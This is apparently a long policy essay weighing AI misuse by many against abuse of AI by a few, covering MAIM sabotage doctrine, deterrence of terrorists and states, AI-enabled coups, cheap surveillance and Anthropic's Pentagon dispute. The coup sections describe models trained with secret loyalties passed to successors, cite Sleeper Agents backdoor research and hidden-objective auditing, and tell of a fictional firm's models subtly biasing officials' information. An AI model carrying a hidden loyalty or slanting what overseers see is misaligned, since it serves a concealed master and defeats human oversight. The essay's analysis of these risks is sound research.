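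Some lone attackers expect to die or don't care about prison, so no punishment will deter them. A school shooter who plans to kill himself at the end is one example, and a higher chance of being caught wouldn't deter him either. Other lone attackers do care about punishment but think that nobody will catch them. Kaczynski, the Unabomber, took great pains to stay hidden, which suggests that he feared punishment and that a higher chance of detection might have deterred him.

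### Restraining intent and restraining capability

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, bases its policy on such differences and proposes one method for rival powers and another for everyone else.

The method for deterring rival powers concerns superintelligence, AI that is far better than humans at nearly every mental task. If one state tries to build it first and loses control of it, every other state is in danger. If the state keeps control, it may be able to dictate terms to its rivals. Because both outcomes threaten rivals, Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to wreck the project before it is finished, and expect the state to foresee this and not try. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

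The sabotage would come in stages. A rival would first spy on the developer's messages and staff, then interfere covertly, for instance by corrupting a model's weights or making chips fail more often. Next would come open cyberattacks on data centres and the power plants that supply them, then missile strikes on the same targets, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China are already in this situation, whether or not the two governments realise it. To keep it stable, they want states to announce the stages in advance, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that a rival can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.

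These threats restrain what a government intends to do. Hendrycks and colleagues consider "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states) too unpredictable to deter this way, so states must instead limit what these actors can do by controlling chips, weights and access to models. In a separate commentary, Hendrycks writes that powerful nations can deter each other in various ways but that nothing robustly deters non-state actors.

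Simple arithmetic gives some support to this division. Deterrence that works on most people is very valuable while few people have a capability, but much less so once many do. Suppose the threat of punishment stops nine out of ten would-be attackers, so that each capable person's chance of attacking in a given year falls from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million. If a million people have the capability, the chance of at least one attack in a year falls from 9.5 per cent to about 1 per cent. If 100 million have it, the chance is still 63 per cent with deterrence.

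Hendrycks and colleagues argue that publicly releasing weights capable of helping to make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than their theft by a rival superpower such as China. A government that stole the weights would risk losing its cities and its regime if it used them to start a plague. Publication gives the same weights to everyone, including the people most likely to want a plague. They add that keeping a superpower's spies out would take years of extreme effort and drive away foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They would accept security good enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees.

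The ranking is convincing for pathogens, which no ordinary government has much reason to release. It is less convincing for capabilities that a government would want to use, such as breaking into a rival's military networks. It also depends on a company being able to keep terrorists out even though a superpower can get in. The difference in ability between the two may be shrinking. If criminals can one day buy the skill that GPT-6.2 Astra showed in the Zero Energy test, they may also be able to break into a data centre that Chinese intelligence can enter.

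### Terrorists with something to lose

Trager and Zagorcheva reject the claim that nobody can deter terrorists. They think this claim rests on three beliefs: that terrorists are irrational, that they are so committed to their cause that they don't fear punishment, and that they have no "return address" for retaliation.

Terrorist groups mostly have ranked goals and choose methods that serve those goals, whatever the state of mind of individual members. Deterrence requires only that the expected consequences have some influence on that choice.

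Commitment is a harder problem, and they have two answers to it. One is that a large attack needs people to lead, finance, recruit, forge documents and rent flats, as well as someone to carry it out. A financier with a business and a family has more to lose than a suicide bomber, and a government that regularly hunts down financiers may deter others. The plot behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 took about five years, from the first recruiting in Hamburg through visas and flying lessons to the hijackings, and at each step somebody could have lost his nerve. The early steps are the hardest to detect, but they also need the least deterrence, because success is still so uncertain that a small risk may be enough to put people off.

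Terrorists who are willing to die may still be deterred by a threat to their cause. Most terrorist groups care mainly about a local conflict, which a powerful outside state can often tip either way. The state can therefore offer to stay out if the group meets its conditions. The main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group in the southern Philippines. The American and Philippine governments accommodated some of its political aims and made clear that it would lose these gains if it worked with al-Qaeda. Trager and Zagorcheva prefer this approach to attacking every group at once, which gives the groups a reason to help each other.

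They concede that the method fails against a highly committed group that wants nothing its opponent could ever grant. Among the opponents of the United States, they think only parts of the al-Qaeda network fitted that description. They also warn that such a group may keep quiet for a few years while it prepares a bigger attack, so that deterrence seems to be working when it is not.

Trager and Zagorcheva cite a 1996 agreement in which Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, set limits on whom they would attack. They wrote that it had generally held up to that point, but the two sides went to war in July 2006, a few months after the article appeared. Ten years of partial restraint has some value, but a policy on engineered pathogens should be much more reliable, because a single failure could kill millions.

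The deeper problem is that both answers depend on terrorists working in groups, and Amodei worries that AI will replace the group. If a model supplies the expertise and the work is cheap, the attacker doesn't need a trained chemist or a financier, the people threats are most likely to frighten. A loner also has no local conflict in which he could be offered concessions, and no supporters to offend. He is therefore free of an older restraint. *Global Counterterrorism* quotes the terrorism researcher Brian Michael Jenkins, who recalls that earlier terrorists worried about group cohesion, public outrage and the opinion of the people they claimed to represent.

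AI has gone further towards replacing an attacker's helpers in computer security than in biology, where an attack still seems to require laboratory skill, equipment and suppliers. So Trager and Zagorcheva's argument probably still holds for most serious biological plots, but it will hold for fewer if AI makes helpers unnecessary.

### Finding the attacker

A government cannot punish an attacker it cannot identify, but Lieber and Press (2013) argue in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* that a state could not escape retaliation by giving terrorists a nuclear weapon and denying it. There has never been a nuclear terrorist attack, so they looked at how often investigators traced non-nuclear ones.

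The deadlier the attack, the more often investigators found out who did it. In *The Sham of All Fears*, a summary of their article, Lieber and Press report that about three-quarters of attacks that killed at least 100 people were traced to the perpetrators, as were 36 of the 37 attacks that killed ten or more on the territory of the United States or a major ally. Leah (2013) notes in *Article Review 25* that the rate for terrorist attacks of all sizes is only 40 to 45 per cent. Lieber and Press attribute the difference to effort, because after a massacre a powerful government will spend almost anything, and threaten almost anyone, to learn who was responsible.

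Once the terrorists were identified, their sponsor would be easy to find. Few states sponsor terrorism, most groups have only one or two sponsors, and in 2013 Pakistan was the only sponsor that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. A ruler who fears retaliation would therefore not give terrorists a bomb. If he didn't fear it, he wouldn't need terrorists, because he could use the bomb himself.

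A reader asked Press whether a government might blame a rogue commander. Press replied that an adviser who proposed this to Iran's leader would be hanged, because the plan would leave the whole country at the mercy of its enemies. He accepted that a rogue commander could get a bomb if a regime collapsed. Leah, who finds the article persuasive, points out that it assumes the material came from a state rather than from an individual such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad.

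Thirty-seven attacks is a small sample, so by the usual statistical standard the true rate could be as low as 86 per cent. Even at that rate, a ruler who could lose a country would be taking a bad risk. The larger question is whether a result about bombs also applies to AI.

Terrorists need someone to supply the material for a nuclear weapon. The Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* observes that every route by which they could get such a weapon involves a deliberate act or negligence by a state. The threat of punishment can make the few states that hold the material guard their stocks. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can guard them in this way. Everybody knows which company released the model, but thousands of people may have downloaded it, and neither the company nor its government can tell which of them later misused it. A hostile state could also help terrorists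 without contacting them, by letting one of its companies publish a dangerous model and calling it a contribution to science.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted cyberattacks may also be harder to trace. If so, an attacker may take risks he would otherwise avoid, and a great power may retaliate against the wrong country. They offer no measurements, but the suggestion is plausible. Investigators often recognise hackers by the tools they write and the mistakes they repeat, but the attackers the NCSC has observed combine freely available software with cheap open models, as a great many other people do.

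Deterrence also depends on how the attacker gets his model. If he uses a closed service, the police can ask the company for records of his account, payments and questions, but no company has such records if he runs open weights on his own computer. Closed access therefore supports deterrence as well as denial, though advocates of nonproliferation seldom mention this. It relies on the same records that worry people who fear surveillance. AI can also help investigators, because much of their work is searching large amounts of data for patterns, but nobody has shown whether they or the attackers gain more.

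Biological attacks were hard to trace before AI. The FBI took almost seven years to name Bruce Ivins as the sender of the anthrax letters, and spent part of that time pursuing a different scientist. With a contagious disease, investigators may not even be able to establish that an attack took place. Scientists and intelligence agencies were still arguing about the origin of COVID-19 years after it appeared. Lieber and Press's figures come from attacks with guns and bombs, which were clearly crimes, so they are rather weak evidence about a quiet release of a virus, though good evidence about a large conventional massacre.

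### Rogue states between the two methods

Hendrycks and colleagues put small pariah states in the same category as terrorists. This grouping is hard to justify under the conditions for deterrence, because a pariah state has borders, a capital and rulers who want to stay in power.

The best-known argument that such rulers respond to threats is in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz, 1981), which argued that a slow spread of these weapons to more countries would make war less likely. In a conventional war, a ruler can hope to win or at least limit his losses, and rulers often miscalculate. Against a nuclear-armed enemy, even a slight chance of losing a few cities outweighs almost anything he could gain. Even a ruler who isn't clever can see this, as long as he is "sensitive to costs", a phrase Waltz takes from the political scientist Shai Feldman. A small arsenal is enough to deter an attack,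 because an enemy who strikes first can't be sure of destroying every warhead.

Waltz thought Western fears about irrational third-world rulers came more from prejudice than from evidence. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya and Idi Amin of Uganda, the usual examples at the time, both talked wildly about foreigners but became cautious once punishment looked likely. He also expected weak states to behave more carefully than strong ones because they had more to fear.

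His opponent, the political scientist Scott Sagan, accepts that leaders mean to act rationally but doubts that their armed forces will let them. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later book that he and Waltz wrote as a debate, Sagan lists three requirements for stable deterrence. Neither side may attack while the other is still building its first weapons, both sides must have forces that would survive a first strike, and nobody may fire a weapon by accident or without permission. Military organisations threaten all three. Officers tend to see war as likely in the long run, which makes an early war look better than a late one, and they follow routines that weren't designed for the crisis at hand. Many of the countries that might acquire nuclear weapons also have weak civilian control over their armies. Sagan compares the Cold War to walking across thin ice, and doesn't think that one successful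 crossing by two countries makes it safe for others.

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Waltz and Sagan unfair, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. This has some merit, and the same reasoning explains why a large number of capable people is dangerous. But the argument ignores half of Waltz's case, which is that nuclear weapons prevent conventional wars. If he is right about that, one nuclear disaster would have to be weighed against the wars that did not happen. So far, events have fit Waltz's view better than his critics expected. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945, though we would also expect that record if the risk were high and people had been lucky.

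Neither man's argument transfers easily to AI. Waltz wrote about governments, and his reasoning about rulers with cities to lose does not apply to a loner. He also made an exception for rapid spread, which he thought could be destabilising because states need time to learn to live with the weapons. Open AI models now follow closed ones by months. People who quote "more may be better", from his subtitle, in support of open weights are drawing a conclusion that he did not.

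He does, however, give advocates of nonproliferation a reason to stop treating rogue states like large terrorist groups. North Korea is a middle case. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves report that it has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, so threats have not stopped it from committing crimes. Yet it has never used its nuclear weapons, and releasing a contagious pathogen would make even less sense for a government that has to go on living next to its victims. The threat of overwhelming retaliation probably deters such a state from causing a catastrophe, but not from doing a great deal of lesser harm.

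Rogue states can usually be deterred, except when a regime is about to fall and has nothing left to lose, or when a commander acts without orders. These exceptions justify keeping the worst capabilities away from such states where doing so has few drawbacks. But the evidence doesn't support listing rogue states as undeterrable, and proponents of the reply would have a stronger case if they left them out.

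### Would the threat of sabotage hold?

Sagan's first requirement is that nobody attacks a rival while it is still building its weapons. MAIM relies on the opposite, a readiness to attack a rival's unfinished project. Israel made such an attack in June 1981, when it bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq. Waltz, writing soon afterwards, thought the raid had made Arab governments more determined to get nuclear weapons and more secretive about it, and that Israel would have to keep striking at growing risk. A state that lost a data centre might react in the same way. But data centres are harder to hide than a weapons laboratory, and in a fast race even a delay of a few months might be worthwhile.

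In 2025, Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, took the doctrine apart for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. For simplicity he supposes that the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur, and he reduces the argument to three claims, with his own estimate of how likely each is if the ones before it are true:

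| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence | About 70% |
| China would respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| The United States would back down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |
| All three | About 25% |

The percentages are one analyst's judgement, and small changes to each would change the combined figure a lot. If each were 80 per cent, it would be about half. The reasons behind the percentages are more useful. China might fail to see the danger in time, since many influential people there doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence. It might expect to catch up by copying. It might also be afraid to bomb the territory of a nuclear power, and the United States might not believe that China would do so.

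Delaney's most serious doubt is that there is no clear line. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a state can approach superintelligence by adding a few more chips each month, and no single month's addition would seem worth a war. Delaney also offers a reply, which is that NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before someone shoots it down, and Russia is still more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. Sabotage that begins with small acts can also show a rival where the line is before either side does something irreversible.

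Readers of the commentary by Hendrycks raised more practical objections. One said that cyberattacks rarely disable anything for longer than days or weeks, and that American companies have dozens of large data centres. Another expected any state serious about superintelligence to put its computers deep underground, where a rival could neither reach them nor tell how far the work had got. Hendrycks and colleagues had already estimated that such a bunker would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary data centre and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and that a rival could sabotage it during construction.

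The doctrine's use of covert attacks also conflicts with its goal of deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert cyberattacks partly because training runs are so erratic that the victim may mistake the damage for a bug. That makes the attack safer for the attacker, but a government that thinks it has a bug will fix it and carry on. Covert sabotage can therefore delay a project, but to deter one, the attacker has to reveal the sabotage to the victim and give up that safety.

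A reader of the AI Safety Newsletter passed on a question from the writer Robert Wright: if forecasts of superintelligence are right, shouldn't a rational adversary have started sabotaging American projects already? One may have done so, and engineers may have mistaken the sabotage for chip failures. The reader suggested that rivals expect espionage to keep them close enough to the leader. If so, they have little reason to attack, and the prospect of being copied restrains the leader.

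The claim that publication may be worse than theft does not depend on MAIM working. MAIM is a threat against building superintelligence, while the argument about stolen weights relies on the older and better-tested threat of retaliation against a state that uses a weapon.

### Threats that stop at the border

According to premise 4 of the reply, rivals are among those who can constrain a small number of holders. Rivals can constrain what a government does to them, but deterrence theory mostly doesn't cover what a government does to its own people.

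Waltz argues that even an erratic ruler counts costs. His example is Idi Amin, who he says stopped goading Britain once it looked as if Britain might send troops. In the same sentence, he mentions that Amin was slaughtering members of tribes he disliked. Elsewhere he considers a civil war in which one side fires a nuclear warhead at the other, and calls this a national tragedy but not an international one. That distinction is reasonable for Waltz's purpose, because he was asking about peace between states. But a comparison of misuse by many with abuse by few must include national tragedies, because they are a large part of what critics of concentrated control fear.

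The conditions for deterrence are not met when a government represses its own citizens. The citizens can usually identify the government responsible, but they lack the means to punish it. Foreign governments may have the means, but few would risk war with a nuclear power to protect its citizens, and its rulers know this. Sabotage of AI projects would not solve the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable, but in their doctrine a rival attacks a project because it threatens the rival's own survival. A government that used AI only to control its own population would give other states no such reason to attack. A stable balance between states might even make that government more secure at home, because it makes foreign intervention more dangerous.

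This also limits the comparison between theft and publication. A superpower that steals a model may be too afraid of retaliation to use it against another country but still be free to use it against its own citizens.

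## How control by a few can be abused

A government that turns AI on its own citizens has little to fear from foreign retaliation. In the past, repressive governments have still had to worry about their own subordinates, because a dictator can't arrest a hundred thousand people by himself. Premise 4 of the reply depends on courts, rivals and the public to constrain a small number of holders. This has been easier because the holders needed other people to do the work, and AI could reduce that need.

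Amodei writes that people should worry about the use of AI to seize power, "likely substantially more so" than about biological weapons. He offers no figures, and he compares two dangers rather than two policies. Many of the governments he fears would have capable AI whether or not anyone published model weights. His ranking therefore doesn't refute the reply's conclusion, but supporters of that conclusion can't cite him as agreeing with it.

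### The people a ruler needs

People can stop a ruler by refusing to carry out orders, but only if enough of them refuse at once. The plotters who tried to seize power in the Soviet Union in August 1991 held the country's nuclear briefcases and, at least on paper, commanded the army and the KGB. They lost within three days, partly because officers of an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin and his supporters were holding out. In Beijing two years earlier, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square, but the government replaced him and the army cleared the square, killing at least several hundred people.

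*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group take over even an established democracy. A general planning a coup today has to persuade officers, who have to persuade their troops, and any of them may refuse, warn the government or wait to see who wins. A commander whose drones and robots obey only him doesn't need to persuade anyone. Civilian officials can also resist by stalling, leaking documents or resigning. A ruler who dismissed them all would have no one to collect taxes or run the prisons, unless AI systems could do their jobs.

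Workers matter even to a ruler who never faces a coup. They can strike, and their taxes pay for the state, so the state has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, argues that the state would lose that reason if AI companies paid most of the taxes, even if elections continued. (Hadshar wrote the profile too, so the two works are not independent.) Large projects have also needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone who can replace such a workforce with AI no longer has to convince workers that the project is acceptable.

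Human reluctance looks like a rather weak limit on massacres, although Amodei writes that today's autocracies are limited by how inhumane their human servants are willing to be. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a German reserve police battalion of about 500 men. In July 1942 its commander offered to excuse anyone who did not feel able to shoot the Jews of a Polish village. About a dozen men accepted at once, and Browning estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of those assigned to the shooting eventually got out of it. The political scientist Benjamin Valentino concludes in *Final Solutions* (2004) that mass killing needs only a small number of killers and a public that does nothing.

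Soldiers' refusal to obey seems to work better against coups than against the killing of a despised minority. Soldiers in a coup have to act against their own government and perhaps their own neighbours, and each has to guess which side the others will take. A few refusals can change everyone's guess. The economic limit doesn't depend on conscience. So AI might make an existing regime only slightly more willing to kill a minority it already despises, while making it much easier for a small group to take power in a country where it couldn't do so now.

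All this is still a forecast. Amodei notes that the drones in the war in Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous, and no government runs on AI officials.

### Loyalty by design

Soldiers in many countries swear loyalty to a constitution and have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders. Whoever builds a military AI system has to decide what it will do when a president orders one thing and a court orders another. If the builders train it to obey the president, the president gets an army that will never refuse an order. If they train it to obey the law, someone still has to decide what the law requires, and the company that trains the system may influence that decision.

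The first arrangement is at least visible. *AI-Enabled Coups* also describes secret loyalties, which could develop as follows:

1. Someone with access to a model's training, such as a company's chief executive or a foreign spy, trains it to favour him in rare circumstances and to behave normally otherwise.
2. Testers find nothing, because those circumstances don't come up in the tests.
3. The model helps to train its successors and passes the loyalty on.
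4. The government and the army install the successors.
5. The right circumstances arrive, and the systems act for him.

Researchers have shown that the first two steps are possible on a small scale. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A rule about dates is much simpler than a plan to take over a country, and nobody has shown that a loyalty can survive several generations of models.

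Investigators can also detect a model's hidden aims, but this depends on their access to the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model trained to pursue a concealed aim. Three teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only question the model, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find it. This supports one of the critics' complaints about closed models, since most outsiders are in the fourth team's position. A company could address this by publishing the weights, but it could also give a few independent inspectors the access that the first three teams had.

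Dividing power among more holders makes people safer only when the others can stop the one who misuses it. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of having built in a secret loyalty. With one supplier, the risk of a coup is 5 per cent. With three, the risk is at most 0.7 per cent if a coup needs the systems of at least two suppliers loyal to the same person, but 14 per cent if the systems of any one supplier are enough. These figures are invented, but one supplier's systems could be enough in practice. 80,000 Hours points out that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the other forces not to intervene.

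### Exclusive use of the best models

A small group could also gain power by keeping a capability to itself. The people in charge of an AI project, or the officials who supervise it, might have sole use of a system that is better than any human at designing weapons, planning, persuading and breaking into computers. They could use it to increase their power until nobody could resist them. For example, they could hack the military systems of another country, or of their own, and disable them all at once.

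The danger depends on the size of the lead. Companies already use models internally before they release them, but in December the best open model was only about three months behind the best public closed one, a lead too small to overpower a country. People who fear exclusive use usually expect AI to start doing most AI research. Each generation would then build a better one more quickly, and a three-month lead could turn into an enormous gap in ability. 80,000 Hours accepts that this feedback may be weak, in which case rivals would keep up. It adds that would-be plotters might hold back for fear that the AI would turn on them.

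A group might gain power without seizing it. The profile describes a fictional scenario in which the American government, afraid of losing to China, merges the country's AI projects under a council of officials and executives. A company called Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's computer systems. Its models draft the proposals, assess them and filter the information that members receive, always with a slight bias towards Apex. When the president tries to block a merger, economic models forecast a collapse and he gives up. Most citizens get their news and advice from weaker versions of the same models, and see nothing to worry about.

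The story is fiction and depends on nobody noticing the bias for years. But it identifies a weakness in premise 4, which assumes that courts and the public will know when there is something to object to. A coup is obvious, whereas a judge cannot rule on a bias that nobody has detected. (Whether nonproliferation creates such control is the subject of "Whether limiting spread requires concentrated control".)

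### Surveillance becomes cheap

In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people, about one for every 180 citizens, and used well over 100,000 informers. People had to listen to the tapes and read the letters, so the Stasi couldn't watch everyone closely.

Suppose an AI model could read and assess everything one citizen writes, and everything he says near a microphone, for a cent a day. For 16 million people, roughly East Germany's population, that comes to $160,000 a day, or $58 million a year, enough to pay perhaps a thousand officers. The one-cent price is invented, but if the cost of using AI keeps falling as fast as Roodman and Bye found, even a price of a dollar a day would drop to a cent in about two years.

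A model could also draw conclusions from what it reads. Amodei expects that a powerful system could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly, and find groups of the disloyal before they grow. Protests and coups depend on people learning that others agree with them, so finding these groups early would stop opposition before it spread. The list would contain mistakes, but a government that wants to frighten people can tolerate them. The law may not prevent this kind of surveillance, even in a democracy. Amodei thinks the United States government could probably record all conversations in public places without violating the Constitution, and that until now there would have been too many recordings for anyone to sort through.

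Surveillance depends less than the other mechanisms on control of the best models. Transcribing calls and sorting messages are fairly easy tasks, and any government can download an open model to do them. A government also needs control of the telephone network, the cameras and the police, but it mostly has that already. Wide access to AI may help dissidents in other ways, but it does not prevent state surveillance. Critics who cite surveillance as a reason for open weights should admit that open weights also help the police.

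### Companies, elected governments and autocracies

"A few" can mean a company's managers, the ministers of an elected government or a ruling party, and different things constrain each of them.

| Holder | What it lacks | Who can constrain it | How AI could weaken the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | An army, police and legal authority | The state, competitors, its own staff | Secret loyalties, influence over users, fewer staff |
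| Elected government | The right to stay in power or ignore the law | Voters, courts, the legislature, officials and soldiers who refuse | Loyal systems replace those who might refuse |
| Autocracy | Certainty that its servants will obey | Rivals within the regime, its dependence on workers, foreign states | Loyal systems, complete surveillance, less need for workers |

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious risk, followed by democracies with advanced AI, then other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and an existing system of high-tech surveillance, which it has used to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The ranking suits his company, Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, and Amodei uses it to argue against selling China chips. His reasons are still good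 grounds for concern about repression inside China, but they are weaker evidence that China will dominate other countries, because it would need better AI than the United States has to do that.

A company would find it hard to build the tools of a police state without breaking the law or at least attracting suspicion. Amodei thinks it could still use its products to manipulate millions of users. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to do this, not to stockpile military hardware, and not to let individuals use huge amounts of computing power unaccountably. A company's staff can constrain it more than its formal rules do. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but reinstated him within five days, after nearly all the employees threatened to leave. The staff used their power to support him, but in another dispute they could use it against him. A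 company that had replaced its staff with AI would no longer face this constraint.

Elected governments have the best record. Mature democracies almost never suffer coups, and few democracies slide all the way to dictatorship. But their safeguards assume that many people take part in using force. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could direct an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He wants other branches of government to be directly involved in overseeing such weapons.

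Strengthening one constraint can weaken another. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government supervision of AI companies would make it harder for a company to seize power but might make it easier for officials to do so.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon's use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, because it thought Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing and believed that existing law had not anticipated AI surveillance.

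On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that no supplier would ever hold a veto over his department. He gave it three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the administration barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

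Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and was discussing using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in sensitive work. The court accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

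On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the second designation, which was made under a broader law from 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off, but the majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training and that the department cannot use old versions indefinitely. Good intentions made no difference, because the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that the next supplier would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

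On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

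Both sides in the dispute can claim to be resisting abuse by a few. Americans elected the president, not Anthropic, and they cannot vote out a company that can forbid lawful military operations. Amodei himself said in February that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. On the other hand, a promise to use AI only lawfully offers little protection where the law has gaps, and few suppliers will refuse a government that can ruin them for refusing. The dispute is over who may rule out these uses, and it is not evidence that the department had begun them.

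The case is mixed evidence on premise 4. A court ruled against the president and the Secretary within six months, but the appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation in the meantime. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court considered one company's financial losses less important than keeping judges from managing the supply of military AI during an active conflict. Judges may be just as cautious in a crisis that a government exploits to take more power. The legal questions also concerned how the government may treat a supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not stop another company from providing AI for mass surveillance.

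The dispute over Anthropic's restrictions makes them sound stronger than they were. They existed only in the contract, and the company could neither see how the department used Claude nor stop it. Hegseth said that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. The department could also run an open model without anyone's permission. A supplier's refusal may delay a government and draw attention to what the government wants, but it can't replace a law. Amodei supports new legislation on civil liberties, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

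### What governments and terrorists have done

Critics of concentrated control often point out that governments have killed far more people than terrorists. The best-known total comes from the political scientist R. J. Rummel. In *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting soldiers killed in battle. He later raised his total for the century to 262 million, mainly by adding deaths from the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward and many more deaths under colonial rule.

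Many historians think Rummel's numbers are too high. He collected published estimates of very uneven quality and chose a figure between the extremes, so a few wild guesses could raise the result. He attributed about 43 million deaths to Stalin. In *Hitler vs. Stalin* (2011), the historian Timothy Snyder, who had access to the Soviet archives, put deliberate killings under Stalin at around 6 million, or 9 million including foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps. Tomislav Dulić's *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (2004) found similar exaggeration in Rummel's figures for Yugoslavia. Valentino's range for deaths from mass killing in the twentieth century is 60 to 150 million.

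The Global Terrorism Database, compiled at the University of Maryland, covers attacks by non-state actors from 1970 onwards. It records roughly 150,000 deaths up to 2000, with most of 1993 missing.

| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rummel, 1994 | Murder by governments | 1900–1987 | 169 million |
| Rummel, revised | The same, with more famine and colonial deaths | 1900–1999 | 262 million |
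| Valentino | Mass killing | Twentieth century | 60 to 150 million |
| Global Terrorism Database | Terrorism by non-state actors | 1970–2000 | About 150,000 |

If terrorists had killed at the same rate throughout the century, the total would be about half a million, which is less than a hundredth of Valentino's lowest figure. Different ways of counting could change this estimate considerably. Researchers disagree about whether a massacre by rebels in a civil war is terrorism, and no count of victims includes deaths in wars that attackers helped to start, as a handful of conspirators did in Sarajevo in 1914. But no reasonable correction would make the two totals similar.

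The comparison is much weaker evidence about the future, because governments had armies, prisons and control of the food supply, and terrorists had none of these. Amodei notes that past terrorists did not use contagious agents because they were unable to make or obtain them. The low number of deaths they caused does not show what terrorists would do if they were able to kill millions. Using the twentieth-century totals to dismiss the reply assumes that the spread of AI will not give them that ability.

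The record is better evidence about governments, since they already had the means to kill on a large scale and some of them did. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979 without any advanced technology. Still, most of the deaths in these totals occurred under a few dictatorships. Rummel concluded that democracies kill far fewer people than governments with absolute power, so his figures are weak evidence about how a company that answers to courts or a ministry that answers to voters would behave. Democracies did worse in their colonies, where the people they ruled could not vote. The difference seems to have been whether the victims had any power over the people in charge.

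Power can be concentrated within a country even if many countries have advanced AI. The twentieth century had dozens of independent governments, but their number did not protect the citizens of the worst ones. Citizens would be similarly unprotected if 50 governments had advanced AI and each used it without limits at home.

### How long it could last

Nazi Germany lasted 12 years and the Soviet Union 69, and the Soviet government became much less murderous after Stalin died. 80,000 Hours gives three reasons why an AI-supported regime might last longer. Strikes and uprisings would have little effect if machines did the work and the fighting. A dictator could leave AI systems in charge to pursue his aims after his death. A regime that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies to defeat it. Whether a disaster is permanent can matter more than how many people it kills. *The AI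 Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a disaster that affects a tenth of humanity catastrophic if civilisation can recover, but classes a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, along with human extinction.

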